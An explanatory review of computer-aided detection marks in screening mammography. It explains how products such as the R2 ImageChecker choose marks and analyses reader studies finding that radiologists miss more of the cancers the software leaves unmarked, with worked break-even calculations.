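# Computer-aided detection marks in mammography and the cancers they leave unmarked

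## How computer marks are used when mammograms are read

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image for a human reader to examine. In breast screening, the image is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the reader is a radiologist or another clinician with special training. The marks are meant to keep readers from overlooking cancers. No CAD product marks every cancer, and reader studies since 2001 have found that people using marks can miss more of the unmarked cancers than they would without marks. Highlights on machine-written patient summaries, which point clinicians to statements that need checking, could similarly make clinicians worse at finding errors that aren't highlighted.

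### The screening examination

A screening examination usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. The cranio-caudal view is taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique view at an angle from the side. The reader studies the four images, often alongside the woman's earlier mammograms, and makes one decision about her. The reader either calls her back for further tests (a recall), which may include more imaging and a biopsy, or returns her to routine screening.

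Very few women who are screened have cancer. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, used 10,096 cases from the 1996 screening round at two UK centres. The original readers had found 85 cancers, a little over eight per thousand cases. At that rate, someone who reads 5,000 cases a year, roughly the workload of the study's readers, will find about forty cancers.

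In single reading, one person decides whether to recall the woman. In double reading, two people read the same case separately, and the centre needs a rule for when they disagree. One of the two UK centres recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. The other used a five-point scale. A score of three or more from either reader meant recall, and a score of two led to a discussion. CAD attracted interest partly because one reader with the software might do the work of two.

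The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) estimated that routine screening in the United States misses 20 cancers for every 80 it finds. In about half of those 20, the reader overlooks visible signs of cancer, and in the rest the signs look benign. Computer-aided detection (CAD) addresses the overlooked cancers. A mark can prompt a reader to look at a spot again, but the reader still has to judge what is there.

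### From image to mark

The R2 ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, and later by Hologic, illustrates how the early products worked. Hologic's *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), the manual for a later version, describes the sequence of steps.

The software first searches each image for candidate areas. It looks for clusters of calcifications, which are tiny bright specks of calcium, counting three or more specks as a cluster if each lies within 3 millimetres of another. It also looks for dense regions, called masses, and for lines that radiate from a common centre. The search also picks up calcified arteries, lymph nodes and places where strands of normal tissue cross.

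The software next scores the candidates and ranks them by how suspicious they are. It measures each one's contrast, shape, size and other features, and compares the results with a database of earlier cases. It also compares the views with one another, since a real lesion often appears in both views of a breast and has no counterpart in the other breast.

The software marks candidates that rank above a fixed threshold, up to eight calcification marks and four mass marks for an ordinary four-view case. The reader sees a triangle over a cluster of calcifications, an asterisk over a mass, and a pointed cross where the two coincide.

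The software does not show candidates that score below the threshold, so an area of the breast may be unmarked for several reasons. The software may have found nothing there. It may have found a cancer but scored it slightly too low, or dropped it because other candidates had filled the maximum number of marks. Or the only sign of cancer may have been one that the software does not look for, such as a change since the last mammogram, thickened skin or a nipple that has drawn inwards. The reader cannot tell which of these explanations applies. The ImageChecker was also less sensitive to masses wider than 2.5 centimetres, so an unmarked cancer is not always small or faint.

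Some cut-offs also differ between products. iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009), for a rival system, describes much the same steps but allows up to 4.1 millimetres between specks. Three specks 3.5 millimetres apart could therefore count as a cluster for SecondLook but not for the ImageChecker.

### Where to set the threshold

At a lower threshold, the software marks more cancers and also more normal tissue. Hologic offered three settings and tested them on 1,355 biopsy-proven cancer cases and 445 normal cases. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the measured rates to an imaginary 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer.

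| Threshold | Cancers marked | False marks per normal case | Normal cases with no marks | Unmarked cancers, out of 80 | False marks, 9,920 women without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 1.0 | 48.3% | about 10 | about 9,900 |
| Middle | 91% | 1.5 | 35.1% | about 7 | about 14,900 |
| Low | 93% | 2.0 | 24.5% | about 6 | about 19,800 |

Switching from the high threshold to the low one correctly marks four more cancers but adds nearly 10,000 false marks, or about 2,500 for each additional cancer. Half a dozen cancers remain unmarked even at the low threshold.

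The earlier ImageChecker that UK researchers tested had similar figures. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) cites a sensitivity (the share of cancers the software marks correctly) of up to 90%, and an average of 2.06 marks per case in one study.

A sensitivity figure like 90% depends heavily on which cancers are counted. In the UK cases that Gilbert and colleagues examined, the software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that the original readers had found in 1996, but only 17% of those found later. Many of the later cancers may have shown little or nothing on the 1996 films, so the 17% is not a fair measure of the software either. But the software is meant to help readers find cancers they overlook, and high sensitivity on the cancers they already find is weak evidence of how well it does that.

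Because cancer is rare, nearly every mark a reader sees is false. At two marks per case, 1,000 women produce about 2,000 marks. If eight of the women have cancer and each cancer gets one correct mark, 99.6% of the marks are false. iCAD gave its users the same figure for the share of marks that fall on normal tissue or benign findings. Readers therefore spend most of their time with CAD dismissing its marks. In one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009), radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Gilbert and colleagues trained their readers for this with practice sets in which the share of cancer cases fell from a quarter to 5%.

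### What the software can do with a case

To find out how marks affect readers, researchers first have to sort the cases by what the software did with them. Alberdi and colleagues used definitions that come down to these four outcomes:

- A correctly marked cancer has a mark on the cancer itself. False marks elsewhere on the images make no difference to this.
- A cancer with marks only elsewhere has at least one mark, but every mark is false.
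- A cancer with no marks leaves the reader looking at a clean set of images.
- A normal case contains no cancer. It may be marked, in which case every mark is false, or unmarked, which is the correct result.

A cancer is unmarked if the images have marks only elsewhere or no marks at all. Alberdi and colleagues use "unmarked" only for images with no marks at all. Of the 312 cancers with complete data in the study by Gilbert and colleagues, 119 had a correct mark, 85 had marks only elsewhere and 108 had no marks. Most of the cancers without a correct mark were found after the 1996 screen.

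The two situations may affect a reader differently. Marks elsewhere give the reader something to inspect and dismiss, while a set of images with no marks can be reassuring. That reassurance is partly justified. At the middle threshold in the table, about 3,480 of the 9,920 women without cancer would have no marks, as would at most seven of the 80 women with cancer. The risk of cancer in a case with no marks is therefore about two per thousand or less, compared with eight per thousand overall. But the reader would have to find the cancers in those few women without any help from the marks.

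### Measuring the reader

Reader sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader recalls. Reader specificity is the share of cancer-free cases a reader does not recall. In the UK study, readers with CAD recalled 45 of 861 normal cases, a specificity of 95%.

A single figure for reader sensitivity can easily hide a change in how often readers find unmarked cancers. Suppose the software marks nine cancers in ten. If readers went from finding half of the unmarked cancers to finding a fifth, their overall sensitivity would fall by only three percentage points, which a study of ordinary size might not detect. Researchers therefore have to count marked and unmarked cancers separately.

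Comparing recall rates for cancers that CAD marked correctly and those it did not proves little about how the marks affect readers. Readers in the UK study recalled 82% of correctly marked cancers and 15% of the rest, but many of the rest came to light only years later. Cancers that are hard for software also tend to be hard for people. Alberdi and colleagues found that even readers working without marks made more errors on the cases that CAD got wrong. The informative comparison is between readings of the same unmarked cancers with and without CAD.

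In all of these figures, a recall decision applies to the woman rather than to a particular spot on the image. If a reader recalls her because of a false mark in the left breast, and the cancer is in the right, the decision still counts as correct.

### Reading first, marks second

The FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000 on 26 June 1998 for use after the radiologist's initial reading, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The radiologist reads the mammograms in the usual way, switches on the marks, and then goes back to the marked areas on the original images. iCAD asked radiologists to follow the same order with SecondLook, and required them to decide about further tests before switching on the marks. According to the SecondLook manual, they did not need to look at the images again if no marks appeared.

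Readers search all four images and reach a decision before they see the computer's marks. In principle, this order protects against missing unmarked cancers, because the marks can add recalls but should not remove any. However, the protection depends on the quality of the first reading. A reader who knows that marks will follow may search less carefully than one who expects none, and instructions cannot rule that out.

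Alternatively, the marks can be shown from the reader's first look at the case. They can then influence where the reader looks from the start, and the reader has no unaided decision to fall back on. CAD experiments have differed in when they showed the marks, which matters when comparing their results. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers wrote down any abnormalities before they opened the marks. In the UK trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed, readers received the films together with a paper printout showing the marks. Changing the reading order is also a possible remedy for missed unmarked cancers.

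The evidence behind the 1998 approval came from the manufacturer's own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA reported that the device raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe the early evaluations that supported the approval as showing the technology's potential. To estimate potential, researchers count the cancers that readers missed but the software marked. This assumes that readers will act on every correct mark and will still recall every cancer they would have recalled without help. Studies of unmarked cancers later tested the second assumption.

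Manufacturers warned users about missing marks. In its 2008 manual, Hologic wrote that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the software had failed to mark it. iCAD went further and told radiologists that neither the presence nor the absence of a mark should influence their diagnosis in any way. These instructions are sensible, but Hologic's applies only to findings the reader has already noticed, so it doesn't help someone who stops searching too early to notice one.

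Newer products come with similar cautions. Hologic (2024) tells users of Genius AI Detection, a newer kind of CAD that uses deep learning and is trained on large sets of images, that a case containing cancer may carry no mark, though it calls this rare. In 2020 the FDA moved the ImageChecker into a class of devices whose makers must describe the intended reading protocol and the situations in which the device may fail. Makers must also show that the device improves reader performance and break down their test results by factors such as lesion characteristics and stage of disease. Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces the text of the rule. The factors it names do not include whether the software marked the cancer.

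## Early reader studies of cancers the software left unmarked

Researchers had been separating marked from unmarked findings since 2001, when Bin Zheng, Marie Ganott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published an experiment on how the accuracy of the marks affects radiologists. Gur (2005) reprinted the paper in full in *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas*. The Pittsburgh team was worried by earlier work on chest X-rays, in which Krupinski and colleagues had found that when images carried cues, radiologists became much worse at spotting the lung nodules that had none. Breast tissue looks quite different, so it was unclear whether the same would happen with mammograms.

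### Good and bad marks on the same images

Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a computer monitor. The images contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications, spread over 85 of the cases. Biopsies had found cancer in 66 of these 95 abnormalities. The other 29 were benign, so an abnormality that a radiologist missed in this experiment was not necessarily cancer.

Each radiologist read every case five times, with an average gap of 48 days between readings. One reading had no marks. For the other four, the researchers varied the share of abnormalities with a correct mark (90% or 50%) and the number of false marks per image (0.5 or 2). The lower false-mark rate is close to that of the early ImageChecker, which placed about two marks on a four-image case, while the higher rate would place about eight. The marks were on the screen from the start, and the radiologists could switch them off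 and on.

A computer program chose at random which abnormalities to mark. This is the best feature of the design, because the cancers that CAD fails to mark in ordinary use tend to be harder to detect. Here, whether an abnormality was marked did not depend on its difficulty.

With 90% of abnormalities marked and few false marks, the radiologists found significantly more abnormalities for a given number of false alarms than they did without marks. The gain was large for calcifications: they found about 60% of the clusters unaided and about 75% with the more sensitive marking. Their performance fell as the marks became less accurate, and the Pittsburgh team warned that a poor system could do real harm. Extra false marks caused most of the decline for masses, while missing marks mattered more for calcifications.

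The marks had little effect on radiologists when they reported only the areas they felt sure about, but differences appeared as they also reported more doubtful ones. The marks did not change how well the radiologists told malignant abnormalities from benign ones after finding them.

The team also reported that less accurate marking significantly increased the number of misses in unmarked areas. The table gives the averages per radiologist. The last column gives the number of unmarked abnormalities that a radiologist found when reading without marks but missed when reading with them.

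| Abnormalities marked | False marks per image | Unmarked abnormalities | Unmarked and missed | Share of unmarked missed | Missed, but found in the reading with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 5.7 | 57% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 5.7 | 57% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 47 | 14.4 | 31% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 47 | 18.0 | 38% | 5.7 |

Misses rose from 5.7 to 14.4 because there were more unmarked abnormalities to miss. When only half of the abnormalities had marks, 47 were unmarked instead of 10. As a share of the unmarked abnormalities, misses fell from 57% to 31%. The 57% doesn't mean much, though, because a few very faint abnormalities among the ten could account for it.

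The two bottom rows make a fairer comparison because they have the same number of unmarked abnormalities and differ in their false marks. Average misses rose from 14.4 to 18.0, and all seven radiologists missed more. This difference was not statistically significant in the team's own test (P = 0.16), but the rise in the last column, from 3.0 to 5.7, was (P = 0.03). The researchers selected the marks for each condition separately, so one set of 47 may also have been harder than the other.

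Even the last column needs care, because people who read the same case twice often disagree with themselves. The radiologists also missed some abnormalities that they had found unaided and that now had a correct mark. With half of the abnormalities marked, this happened to 4.6 of the 48 marked ones at the lower false-mark rate and 4.9 at the higher, or about 10% at both rates. For unmarked abnormalities, the loss was 6% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher. Much of the loss is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency. Still, adding false marks nearly doubled the losses in unmarked areas and barely changed them in marked areas, which is some evidence that false marks draw readers away from the rest of the image.

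The test conditions were very different from those in a screening clinic. The team chose faint abnormalities, showed only one view of each breast, fixed the contrast and gave the radiologists no earlier mammograms. The kind of marking also changed from one session of 30 cases to the next, so the radiologists had little time to learn how much to trust it. The team thought the effects would probably be larger in people who used only one kind of marking.

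Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) then tested unmarked areas alone in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*. They used 120 mammograms with the same mix of abnormalities and the same five conditions, but only one reader, who ignored every marked spot and reported suspicious areas elsewhere. The reader found 76% of the abnormalities when there were no marks. In the marked conditions, they found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, and did worse when there were more false marks.

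That is a large drop for someone who was deliberately searching the unmarked areas. But it is one person's result, and the percentages don't seem to cover the same abnormalities. The 76% appears to be for all 95, while the lower figures are for only the unmarked ones, of which there may have been as few as ten in some conditions. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues later compared marking conditions again, this time for masses, in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (2004).

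### A large trial with no average effect

The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funded a larger test of the R2 ImageChecker itself. The researchers wanted to know whether a radiographer or other less qualified reader using CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Paul Taylor and colleagues published results in 2004, and Taylor, Champness and colleagues reported on the whole project in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005).

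Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each read 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart and in randomised order. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. A panel of radiologists had classified all 20 as missed by the original readers.

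The researchers told the readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the printout of the CAD marks, and showed them examples of the false marks that CAD often produces. For each case, the readers chose between recall, no recall and two intermediate options that called for discussion.

CAD made no detectable difference to readers' sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without marks. Specificity was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it. Radiologists and radiographers did about equally well in both conditions.

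In a second experiment, Taylor and colleagues gave preference to cancers that CAD had marked when choosing cases. Thirty-five readers read 120 cases, including 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but both gains fell just short of statistical significance.

The first experiment had too few unmarked cancers to show what happened to them specifically. The software left only about 16 of the 60 cancers unmarked, and each set of 60 cases contained one or two cancers with no marks at all. A later re-analysis, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, found that readers reacted to the marks in different ways.

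Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, obtained the trial data and compared each reader's decisions about the same case with and without CAD. The decisions differed about 28% of the time. Some of this inconsistency would be expected of any reader, but when a reader had been unsure about a normal case without CAD, the decision with CAD tended to be closer to "no recall", and this pattern was statistically significant. Decisions about cancers showed no such systematic change.

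The team suspected that readers were reassured when they saw no marks, which would endanger women whose cancers the software had left unmarked.

### A test set with twenty unmarked cancers

Alberdi and colleagues applied a method from reliability engineering that estimates how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. They treated the reader and the software as two parts of one system. The calculation required knowing how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed, and the trial's examples, about 16, were too few to estimate this.

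They therefore built a new set of 60 cases. Thirty of the women had cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. In 11 of those 20 cases, CAD had marked only other places on the mammogram, and in the remaining nine it had marked nothing. The software's manufacturer supplied the cases from a collection it used to train the software.

The researchers wanted to hide how badly the software performed on this set, since readers who noticed might change how they used it. They therefore kept the set similar to those in the trial. It had the same number of cases as each trial set, 30 cancers (five more than the highest number in a trial set), and ten correctly marked cancers (one fewer than the lowest number). Twenty readers from the trial then read the new set with CAD, under the same instructions.

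These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, whereas readers with CAD in the trial had recalled 76%. The lower figure could mean either that the software had misled the readers or that the cancers were unusually hard to see. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but to find out which, they asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD. This group recalled 68% of the cancers.

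| What the software did | Cases | Recalled by 20 readers with CAD | Recalled by 19 other readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal case, with marks | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Normal case, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no marks, which readers with CAD recalled less than half as often as readers without it. The gap was also statistically significant when the software had placed marks only away from the cancer. Nine women had cancers with no marks. In seven of these cases, at most two of the 20 readers with CAD recalled the woman, and in two of the seven, none did. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six recalled one of those two women and four recalled the other.

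The readers with CAD recalled fewer of the women without cancer, and for normal cases with no marks this difference was significant as well.

### How much of the gap missing marks explain

Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. That difference probably didn't matter much, because the trial had found no significant gap between the professions, and because the group with fewer radiologists did better here. The readers without CAD also recorded their findings on a plain diagram of the breasts, while the others had a printout of the actual images.

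A bigger problem is that readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category. They recalled 81% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 90% for readers without CAD. That difference was not statistically significant, but missing marks cannot explain it. The group with CAD may have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

A rough calculation shows how much of the difference a general reluctance to recall could explain. The odds of recall are the number of women a group recalled divided by the number it did not. In four of the five rows of the table, the odds for readers with CAD were between 0.47 and 0.58 times those for readers without it. For cancers with no marks, they were 0.31 times as high. If readers with CAD had been only as reluctant about these cancers as about the other cases, their recall rate would have been about 31%, compared with 46% for readers without CAD, but it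 was 21%. Missing marks are the obvious explanation for the additional ten-point drop, but they may not explain the first fifteen points.

CAD could also have caused the general reluctance, for example if readers felt less need to recall doubtful cases once they had the software's help. Or the two groups may have differed from the start. All 20 readers with CAD and 11 of the 19 others had read the trial's cases without CAD, but the paper reports no comparison of those readings, which would have shown whether one group was already more willing to recall.

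Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six of the most experienced readers from the second group looked again at all 30, knowing where each cancer was. Their estimates of how many readers would recall each cancer closely tracked the actual numbers. The researchers concluded from these readers' answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Four of these cases had no marks, and two had marks only away from the cancer.

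Without those six, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the cancers with no marks, and readers without CAD recalled 54%. For cancers with marks only elsewhere, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences remained statistically significant, but only five cancers with no marks were left. The tests compare one group of readers with another, so they can't establish that a different five cancers would give the same result. By the same rough calculation as before, general reluctance alone would lower the 54% to about 38%, so the missing marks would account for only about five points of the difference.

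It is also not clear that the six cancers were invisible. The published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled these six women in about 44% of readings, more than three times as often as they recalled women without cancer, while readers with CAD recalled the six in about 19%. The cancers may have left faint signs that some readers picked up, in which case excluding them makes the effect of missing marks look smaller than it was. Or readers may have recalled the women for some other reason. The breasts were dense and most of the films were of poor quality, and a recall counted as correct even if the reader was worried about the wrong spot.

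The make-up of the set limits how far the result applies to ordinary screening. Nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or one in three, compared with one or two of the seven to 13 unmarked cases in each of the trial's sets. In ordinary screening, the proportion is about two per thousand or less, as calculated earlier from the manufacturer's figures. Readers who had learned during the trial that an unmarked case was usually normal were now reading a set where this was much less true.

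Some of the readers don't seem to have noticed that the software had got worse. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and eight of those thought the new set had no more cancers than the earlier ones. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones. The experiment therefore tested how people behave when software they have come to trust gets much worse without warning. Alberdi and colleagues made no claim about how often this would harm patients in practice.

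CAD can also lead readers to recall more women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, with and without software that had marked 16 of the 31. They recalled 32% of the cancers without CAD and 42% with it, and 17 of the 19 improved. But all 19 recalled more women overall, and the recall rate among women without cancer rose from 17% to 24%. The odds of recall rose by about half both for women with cancer and for those without, so the marks may have done little more than make these radiologists more willing to recall women. The overall gain in sensitivity does not show whether they recalled more or fewer of the 15 unmarked cancers.

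### The same radiologists with and without marks

Stephen Taplin and colleagues, then at Group Health Cooperative in Seattle, avoided comparing unequal groups by having the same radiologists read every case with and without the software. They published the study in December 2006, and Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reported the main figures.

The researchers selected 341 of more than 56,000 screening mammograms from 1996 to 1998. Of the 341 women, 114 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of the mammogram, 113 were diagnosed during the second year, and 114 remained free of cancer for two years. Nineteen radiologists read all the selected mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart.

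For cancers diagnosed within a year, the results were as follows.

| Cancers diagnosed within a year | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |
| All | 63.2% | 62.0% |

Correct marks hardly helped, and the radiologists recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers when they had CAD. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year. In both periods, the effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked cancers. With CAD, the radiologists were also slightly better at identifying women without cancer.

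This is better evidence than the UK comparison that using CAD lowers recalls of unmarked cancers. There was only one group of readers, so a difference in caution between groups cannot explain the result. The radiologists' habits could have changed over the six months, but a general shift towards fewer recalls should also have lowered the figure for marked cancers, unless the marks offset it. The figures don't separate cases with no marks from those with marks only away from the cancer, so they cannot show whether CAD lowers recalls more when there are no marks at all. A 2026 conference abstract also links current AI software's failures to mark cancers with worse reading (*Automation bias in action* (2026)).

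The size of the loss is uncertain because Patient Care Online gives percentages but no counts. If the figures without CAD average 63.2% across all 114 cancers, about 57% of the cancers were marked and about 49 were unmarked. A fall from 37.4% to 30.1% would then mean that each radiologist missed three or four more of the unmarked cancers with CAD. That should have lowered the overall figure by about three percentage points, but it fell by only 1.2. The percentages for marked and unmarked cancers may therefore cover only some of the 114, perhaps those with a visible mass, or they may come from a statistical model rather than a simple count.

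## Why an unchanged average can hide missed cancers

With CAD, Taplin's radiologists recalled noticeably fewer of the unmarked cancers, yet their overall sensitivity fell by only about one percentage point. In the UK trial, readers' sensitivity did not detectably change. Overall sensitivity combines CAD's effects on marked and unmarked cancers, so it depends heavily on how large each group is.

### Weighing gains against losses

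Let *m* be the share of cancers that the software marks correctly. Suppose that having the marks raises reader sensitivity by *g* percentage points on marked cancers and lowers it by *l* points on unmarked ones. Marked cancers are a share *m* of the total, so the gain adds *m* × *g* points to overall sensitivity. Unmarked cancers are the remaining share, 1 − *m*, so the loss subtracts (1 − *m*) × *l* points:

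net change = *m* × *g* − (1 − *m*) × *l*

The two effects cancel when *m* × *g* equals (1 − *m*) × *l*. Solving for *m* gives the break-even point:

break-even *m* = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Readers find more cancers overall with the marks than without them if the software marks a larger share of cancers than this, and fewer if it marks a smaller share.

The percentages that Patient Care Online reported from Taplin's study show a gain of 0.4 points on marked cancers and a loss of 7.3 points on unmarked ones. The gain and loss cancel out if the software marks about 95% of cancers (7.3 / 7.7). In Hologic's own test, the ImageChecker marked 93% at the lowest threshold.

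Suppose the software marks 900 of 1,000 cancers. Based on Taplin's figures, radiologists using it would find about four more of the marked cancers and about seven fewer of the 100 unmarked ones than they would without it. Overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.4 points, but radiologists would miss about a fifth of the 37 unmarked cancers they would have found without the marks.

The 95% is uncertain because it depends on a very small gain. If correct marks raised sensitivity by 2 points instead of 0.4, break-even would drop to 78%. Patient Care Online gives no margin of error for either figure.

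The share of cancers that software marks in practice also varies. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), an evaluation in clinical use, CAD correctly marked 86 of 113 cancers, or 76%. Batchelor (2006), in *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*, reported a series in which CAD marked 90% of cancers, leaving 34 of 341 unmarked. With Taplin's gain and loss, overall sensitivity would fall by 1.4 points if CAD marked 76% of cancers and by 0.4 points if it marked 90%.

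One later experiment with a deep-learning detector measured a much larger loss of 32 points on unmarked cancers. The table shows the gain on marked cancers needed to offset either loss.

| Share of cancers marked | Gain needed to offset a 7.3-point loss | Gain needed to offset a 32-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.3 points | 32 points |
| 75% | 2.4 points | 10.7 points |
| 80% | 1.8 points | 8.0 points |
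| 90% | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 95% | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |

If readers' sensitivity for unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points, their sensitivity for marked cancers must rise by more than 8 points to improve the average when the software marks 80% of cancers, but by only 1.7 points when it marks 95%. More sensitive software can therefore improve the average even if readers do just as badly on the cancers it leaves unmarked. Out of 1,000 cancers, readers would miss 64 more unmarked cancers when the software marks 80%, and 16 more when it marks 95%.

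This assumes that the loss per unmarked cancer stays the same when the software misses fewer cancers, but it may grow. In their handbook chapter on CAD, Alberdi and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on a computer aid the more they trust it. Readers who rarely see the software miss a cancer may therefore search less carefully for the ones it does miss.

### The formula applied to the UK trial

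The UK trial provides all the quantities in the formula. The software correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues analysed those separately from the other 15. With CAD, the share of cancers that readers missed fell from 14.0% to 12.4% among the 45 and rose from 57.1% to 59.4% among the other 15.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues later repeated the comparison for individual signs of cancer in *CAD in mammography* (2008). They took the paper forms on which the trial's readers had drawn what they saw, and recorded where each drawing was and how suspicious the reader had thought it. They analysed 45 women whose cancers at least one reader had missed. An expert radiologist had identified 82 signs of cancer on their mammograms, and the software had correctly marked 48 of these signs.

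| What the readers had to do | Share marked | Change on marked | Change on unmarked | Net change | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a woman with cancer | 75% | +1.6 points | −2.3 points | +0.6 points | about 60% |
| Judge a sign of cancer suspicious | 59% | +2.0 points | −3.7 points | −0.4 points | about 65% |

Both net changes are too small to distinguish from zero. One is positive and the other negative because the software marked more than the break-even share of the cancers but less than the break-even share of the individual signs. When mark-related gains and losses are similar in size, the average can be slightly positive or slightly negative depending on whether researchers count cancers or signs.

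The changes in recall were not statistically significant separately, but the two changes in readers' judgement of individual signs were. Alberdi and colleagues also analysed the 422 pairs of decisions, out of 2,988, in which a reader was right about a cancer in one condition (with or without CAD) and wrong in the other. On marked cancers, 147 decisions were better with CAD and 113 were worse. On unmarked cancers, 73 were better and 89 were worse. This difference between marked and unmarked cancers was significant (P = 0.03), although the test treated the 422 decisions as independent when they came from only 50 readers and 60 cancers. Many of the changes must be due to readers' ordinary inconsistency.

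Counting individual signs also avoids giving readers credit for recalling a woman whose cancer they failed to identify. This happened in about 13.5% of recalls of the 45 women, 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it. Most CAD studies count such recalls as correct, which can hide part of the loss on unmarked cancers.

Even if the marks helped readers find exactly as many cancers as they caused readers to miss, the marks would still affect which women get a diagnosis. Alberdi and colleagues described this as a possible transfer of risk between groups of patients.

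### From test sets to ordinary screening

Researchers studying unmarked cancers have to include far more of them than a clinic would see, which inflates the overall loss of sensitivity. In the 60-case set that Alberdi and colleagues built, the software had marked only 10 of the 30 cancers. Readers with CAD recalled about 39% of the 20 unmarked cancers, while a separate group without it recalled 57%. That 18-point loss lowers overall sensitivity by 12 points when two-thirds of the cancers are unmarked, but by less than 2 points when a tenth are.

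Using the clinic's value of *m* in the formula, instead of the test set's, can correct for this. That value has to cover interval cancers as well as those found at screening. In the UK trial's set, the software marked 36 of the 40 screen-detected cancers but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers.

A bigger difficulty is that *l* may also differ in the clinic. Readers cannot lose cancers that they would have missed anyway, so the loss can never exceed their unaided sensitivity on unmarked cancers. A 32-point loss, for example, requires an unaided sensitivity of at least 32%. That sensitivity was about 37% in Taplin's study, 43% in the UK trial and 57% in the 60-case set. An experimenter can produce a large loss by removing marks from easily visible cancers, but real software mostly fails to mark cancers that readers also find hard to detect, so the possible loss is smaller.

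Readers may also trust a missing mark more in the clinic, where nearly every unmarked case is normal, than in an experiment where a third or half of the women have cancer. If so, using the marks could lower their detection rate for unmarked cancers more in the clinic than in an experiment.

Other differences between the experiments and the clinic probably reduce the effect. Alberdi and colleagues pointed out that clinic readers have earlier mammograms and medical records, which the experiments often lacked, and that in the UK a second reader usually sees the case too. Readers who use a product every day can also learn which kinds of cancer it misses. Alberdi's team thought the effects they had seen were likely to occur in practice, but nobody can tell from a test set how large they would be in a clinic.

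### When readers and software miss the same cancers

A second check helps only where it catches what the first check misses. Engineers face this problem in systems that run two different programs on the same input and compare the results. If the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, the second one adds less protection than its failure rate would suggest. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this reasoning to a mammogram reader and a CAD system.

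In the UK trial, readers without CAD missed 24.7% of the cancers, and the software left 25% unmarked. If these failures had been unrelated, about 6% of readings would have involved a cancer that both missed (0.247 × 0.25), but 14.3% did. Unaided readers missed 57% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, compared with 14% of those it had marked.

This overlap limits how much the marks can help. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points if readers had made perfect use of the marks. If the software's misses had been unrelated to the readers' misses, the same software could have raised sensitivity by as much as 18.5 points.

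Readers fell far short of even the lower ceiling. Without CAD, they missed marked cancers 314 times, and with CAD they still missed them 279 times. They may have overlooked some correct marks among the false ones, or looked at the marked area and decided that it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues found that readers sometimes dismissed correct marks.

A different group of cancers shows a similar overlap. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* grouped its interval cancers by how visible they had been on the earlier mammogram. The software marked 10 of the 11 that reviewers classed as plain misses, but only 5 of the 20 that had shown minimal signs. (These add up to 15, but the paper gives a total of 16.) CAD was therefore good at catching visible cancers that a reader had overlooked, but much less useful for faint ones.

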